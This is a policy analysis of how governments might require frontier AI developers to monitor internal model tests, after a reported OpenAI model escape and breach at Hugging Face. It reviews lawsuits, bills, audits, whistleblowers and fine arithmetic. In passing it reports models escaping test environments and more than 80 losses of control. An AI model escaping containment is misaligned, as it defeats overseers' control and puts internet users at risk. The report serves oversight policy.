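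Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could benefit OpenAI by creating a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had used the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

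The objection is weak as long as the new duties apply only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, because a start-up below it would owe nothing. The objection would become much stronger if California lowered the threshold, as Kimura had in mind. However, established rivals that had not started monitoring would have to spend more to comply than OpenAI, which had already bought the computing power and hired the staff for its new monitoring. That gives OpenAI a selfish reason to want the rule, but the rule would also be more useful because it would reach companies that had seen no reason to monitor their tests.

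The legislature was in the last days of its session, leaving little time for an amendment. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's earlier lobbying, still welcomed the request. He thought policymakers were slow to accept that a model could be dangerous before its release, and that hearing this from OpenAI helped.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted under existing law. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

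The unfair competition claim treats OpenAI's public assurances as potentially misleading. The company had said it tested experimental models in secure environments under close monitoring. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the environment was flawed, ignored signs of escape and broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, voluntary safety promises will carry a legal risk that the voluntary codes did not create. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

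Public nuisance law normally deals with conditions that endanger a community, such as pollution. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The other companies' disclosures support that point, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

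The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not, including the figure of more than 80 losses of control. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

Bonta also had influence over OpenAI through an agreement made when it restructured in October 2025. He agreed not to object in return for the undertakings in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the non-profit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that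 followed the restructuring, considered the rule about directors the most important concession (*Sept. 2026 Update*).

The agreement binds OpenAI more tightly than a pledge does, because either side can take a dispute to court. However, it contains no explicit duty to report incidents, and the power to halt a release is little help with a model the company never meant to release. OpenAI did brief the safety committee regularly after the breach, but the committee and its powers existed before the agreement, so the briefings may well have happened without it.

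Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the breach. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims of negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially minors, so it does not test how OpenAI contains its models. By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT.

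On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used four days later. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and they quote the companies' own executives on the dangers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 13 November that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The non-profits have a harder task than Bonta, who can point to one breach and ask for better controls at one company. They have to persuade a court that developing such models is itself an unlawful business practice, and their case covers five companies with different records.

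## Choosing an instrument and setting its checks and penalties

OpenAI required monitoring of its internal tests only after the break-in at Hugging Face. A government that wants every frontier developer to monitor its tests has to choose between a voluntary code, an executive order and a binding law. It can choose by making six decisions in sequence, since each one narrows the later choices.

### Six decisions

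1. Which practice should change? It should be something that a person with access could observe, for example that software reads the logs of every test in which a model can use tools, and alerts staff to an escape.
2. Whom must the rule cover? If a single careless developer could cause the harm, or win customers by skipping the work, the rule has to cover them all.
3. How would anyone see a breach? Anybody can notice that a company has no safety framework, but only insiders know that nobody read a log.
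4. What would a breach cost? The cost has to exceed what the developer saves, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
5. How fast must the rule adapt? A duty to report break-ins can stay the same for years, whereas a list of approved monitoring tools would soon be out of date.
6. Must the rule outlast a change of government? Few companies will build a permanent system for a duty that may last a year.

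| Decision | Voluntary code | Executive order | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Suits steps that cost little, such as publishing a document | Suits work that agencies do themselves, such as testing models | Can demand steps that cost sales, such as a delay |
| Coverage | Companies that sign | Agencies and their suppliers, and others only under an older statute | Every developer in that market that meets the definition |
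| Seeing a breach | Whatever signatories publish | Agency tests, often secret | Compulsory reports, inspections and protected whistleblowers |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Lost contracts, or penalties under an older statute | Fines, court orders or removal from the market |
| Speed | Weeks | Weeks to months | Often years, unless a regulator can update the details |
| Durability | Until the company changes its mind | Until a president revokes it | Until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |

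Monitoring of tests needs to be required by law because it uses computing power, a rival could save money by skipping it, and the public cannot see whether it happens. The statute could state the duty and let a regulator update the technical details. A voluntary code may be enough for sharing warnings about new ways to get around safeguards, because every developer gains from hearing them. An executive order is the quickest way to get government testers working.

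A government can also use a code while its legislature debates a statute. The code should ideally have an end date, so that legislators are less tempted to treat the matter as settled.

### Self-reports, auditors, government testers and whistleblowers

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Incidents that only the developer knows about | The developer decides what counts |
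| Paid auditor | Whether internal records match the company's promises | The developer pays the auditor |
| Government testing | Dangers the developer missed or played down | Too few staff, and often only models close to release |
| Whistleblower | Falsified tests and ignored warnings | Depends on someone who knows and dares to speak |

Self-reporting works only if the law defines a reportable incident well. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, has four separate triggers for a report, and three of them require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. A break-in that injured nobody would be more likely to qualify under it than under SB 53. Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further and require reports of some dangerous abilities, such as a model speeding up AI research unprompted. Such definitions can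 take years to settle. Four years after a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident under it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Auditors can read internal records, but they may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client. Licensing gives them a reason to be strict, because they could also lose their licence. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026 that would preempt state laws, calls for audits by bodies that CAISI licenses. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry objected to this "aggressive auditing regime". The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the developers. A shortage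 of auditors is another problem. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee analysis described a version of SB 53 that delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits from the bill.

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they need enough time and people. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline because it was slow or understaffed, the developer could release the model without a completed evaluation.

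Whistleblower protection costs the state little, and CSIS called it highly effective, but New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees, which matters when a developer hires outside firms to run its tests.

Because each method misses different things, using several raises the chance of detection. Suppose an auditor has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular breach, a government tester 20 per cent and a whistleblower 10 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

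1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 50%

In practice it would be lower, because a company that hides a record from its auditor will probably hide it from the government too.

### What a breach would cost

The basic sum for deterrence is:

expected cost = chance of detection × penalty

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes. Its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of that would be about $2 billion.

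The $2 billion is only an illustration, because the EU calculates its fines from the previous year's turnover, which is much lower than current turnover for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $5.6 billion, and 3 per cent of that is $168 million.

Suppose skipping a safety test would save the company $50 million by letting it release a model earlier. The table gives the expected cost of skipping the test.

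| Chance of detection | $1 million fine | $168 million fine | $2.04 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $1.7 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $17 million | $204 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $84 million | $1.02 billion |
| 100% | $1 million | $168 million | $2.04 billion |

The largest fine deters once the chance of detection passes about 2.5 per cent, and the middle one once it passes about 30 per cent. The $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. These calculations assume that the authority wins its case and imposes the maximum. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, even the largest fine would need a detection chance of about 25 per cent to deter.

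Some federal bills set daily fines instead, which gives a company a reason to end a breach quickly. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act of July 2026 would fine a company at least $100,000 for each day that a model stayed available in breach of its rules (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set the minimum at $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so even the $1 million minimum is only about half of one per cent of its revenue, and a company could choose to pay it and continue the breach.

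The wording of a penalty matters as much as its size. Roll Call reported that the Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, while the Washington Examiner reported $1 million per violation. For a single breach that lasted 100 days, the maximum fine would be $100 million under the first reading and $1 million under the second.

A breach can cost a developer more in lost business than in fines. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (an invented share), a 30-day withdrawal from that market would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales. A 10 per cent chance of withdrawal would mean an expected loss of $110 million, more than the $50 million saved. An official finding of a breach could also lead a bank or hospital to cancel its contract, and help people who want to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House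 Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers.

High penalties give companies a reason to hide incidents. A law can reduce this incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than the original breach. For example, a law might fine a company $10 million for a breach it reports and $200 million for one it hides. Even with only a 10 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the breach has an expected cost of $20 million, so reporting is cheaper.

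### The bills before Congress

Dozens of bills on AI were before Congress in September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which had the strictest testing scheme, would keep a model off the market until it met federal safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Another bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The newer state bills had all dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

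| Proposal | Date | What developers would have to do | Who would check or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Pass a federal evaluation before release | Energy Department |
| Great American AI Act, draft (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 2026 | Publish safety reports and accept audits | Licensed auditors and CAISI |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | July 2026 | Give access to models 21 days before release | NSA |
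| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 2026 | Accept audits and report incidents within 72 hours | Licensed auditors |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 2026 | Stay able to slow, suspend or shut down models | Homeland Security Department |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz) | September 2026 | Meet federal standards and give access 45 days before release | New AI Safety Board |
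| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | September 2026 | Not build superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

None of them had become law by early December. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that negotiators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election.

### Senator Warner's AI Safety Board

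Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced their bill on 24 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Five days later, on the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposal for binding rules. A board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

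Put through the six decisions, the bill does well on some and poorly on others:

- Practice: access 45 days before release is easy to observe, because the board would know the date on which it got the model. But the rule would have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which only the board's security controls could have covered.
- Coverage: a federal duty would not depend on who signed or on which states had legislated. The definition of a frontier developer would decide the rest.
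- Seeing a breach: the board could test models itself. For most incidents, though, its 30-day deadline is twice as long as California's and six times the EU's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Cost: Roll Call called the standards enforceable but reported no fine. At the $100,000 a day in Warner's July bill, withholding a model for all 45 days would cost $4.5 million.
- Speed: the board could update its standards without waiting for Congress.
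- Durability: a new president could not revoke the statute, but could probably influence how hard a board inside the Commerce Department enforced it.

The July bill would have let a developer release a model whatever the tests found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explained that the bill required neither government approval nor any fix, only guidance that companies could choose to follow. The September bill goes further with binding standards, which Cruz disliked. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". Judges could restrain a board that abused its power, but a company could also use a court case to delay a safeguard, so the law would need to say whether a standard applies during an appeal.

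Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other groups had instead asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed, with standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. Warner's bill would have government set the standards, but Roll Call's account of it mentions no outside audit.

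A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Warner's bill would let companies build stronger models but is meant to make them do so carefully. A ban has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but officials would have to define superintelligence and recognise it before it existed. Reason magazine reported that the Sanders bill therefore also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits.

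Violations are also harder to deter under a ban. A company might expect superintelligence to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the fines in the other bills are all far smaller. A ban would need a very high chance of detection, or penalties other than fines, such as prison for executives or the loss of the company's computing power.

### Objections to binding law

Rules can quickly become outdated. CSIS noted that a fixed computing threshold may cover large models that turn out to be harmless and miss small ones that more efficient training makes dangerous. New York's legislators first tried to cover small models by naming distillation, a way to train one model on the output of another, then removed the reference. A law that named distillation could have missed an equally dangerous model made with a different technique.

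Legislators can let a regulator update the definition of a covered model, or they can define models by what they can do. The U.S. Senate (2026) text of Warner's July bill defines them by capability and includes models that someone could modify to become dangerous. Legislators can also set an end date, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal programme, which would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. These options make a law less predictable for companies, but they counter the claim that only a voluntary code can keep up with the technology.

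Large firms may gain from regulation because they can spread its cost over more sales. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of a company's annual revenue of $500 million, but less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's current annualised revenue. Exempting small companies does not help one that has just crossed the threshold, so duties that increase in stages are better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, would apply its outside assessments only to very large developers. That would leave out a small company that builds a very dangerous model, so the regulator also needs the power to apply the stricter duties to individual models, as the EU has.

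Regulators often know less than the companies they supervise, so it makes sense to start with duties that a small staff can check, such as a deadline for giving access, and to add judgements about the quality of safeguards as the office grows. Their limited knowledge is a weaker reason to have no law, because a voluntary code also needs someone competent to check compliance. A statute can fund that work and require companies to give officials the information they lack. In their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues made a similar case for treating that law as a source of evidence for later ones.

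The last objection is that the rules would not bind rivals abroad. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could have stronger safety without losing that race. Hawley, a Republican, wants compulsory testing on national security grounds.

The strength of the objection depends on the duty. Reporting an incident takes a developer almost no time. Giving testers access 45 days before release need not delay the release if the company is still finishing the model. A long pause or a permanent ban could let a foreign rival catch up, and would need an international agreement to work well. A law can also bind foreign companies that sell where it applies, as the EU's does, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading a foreign model whose weights are already public.
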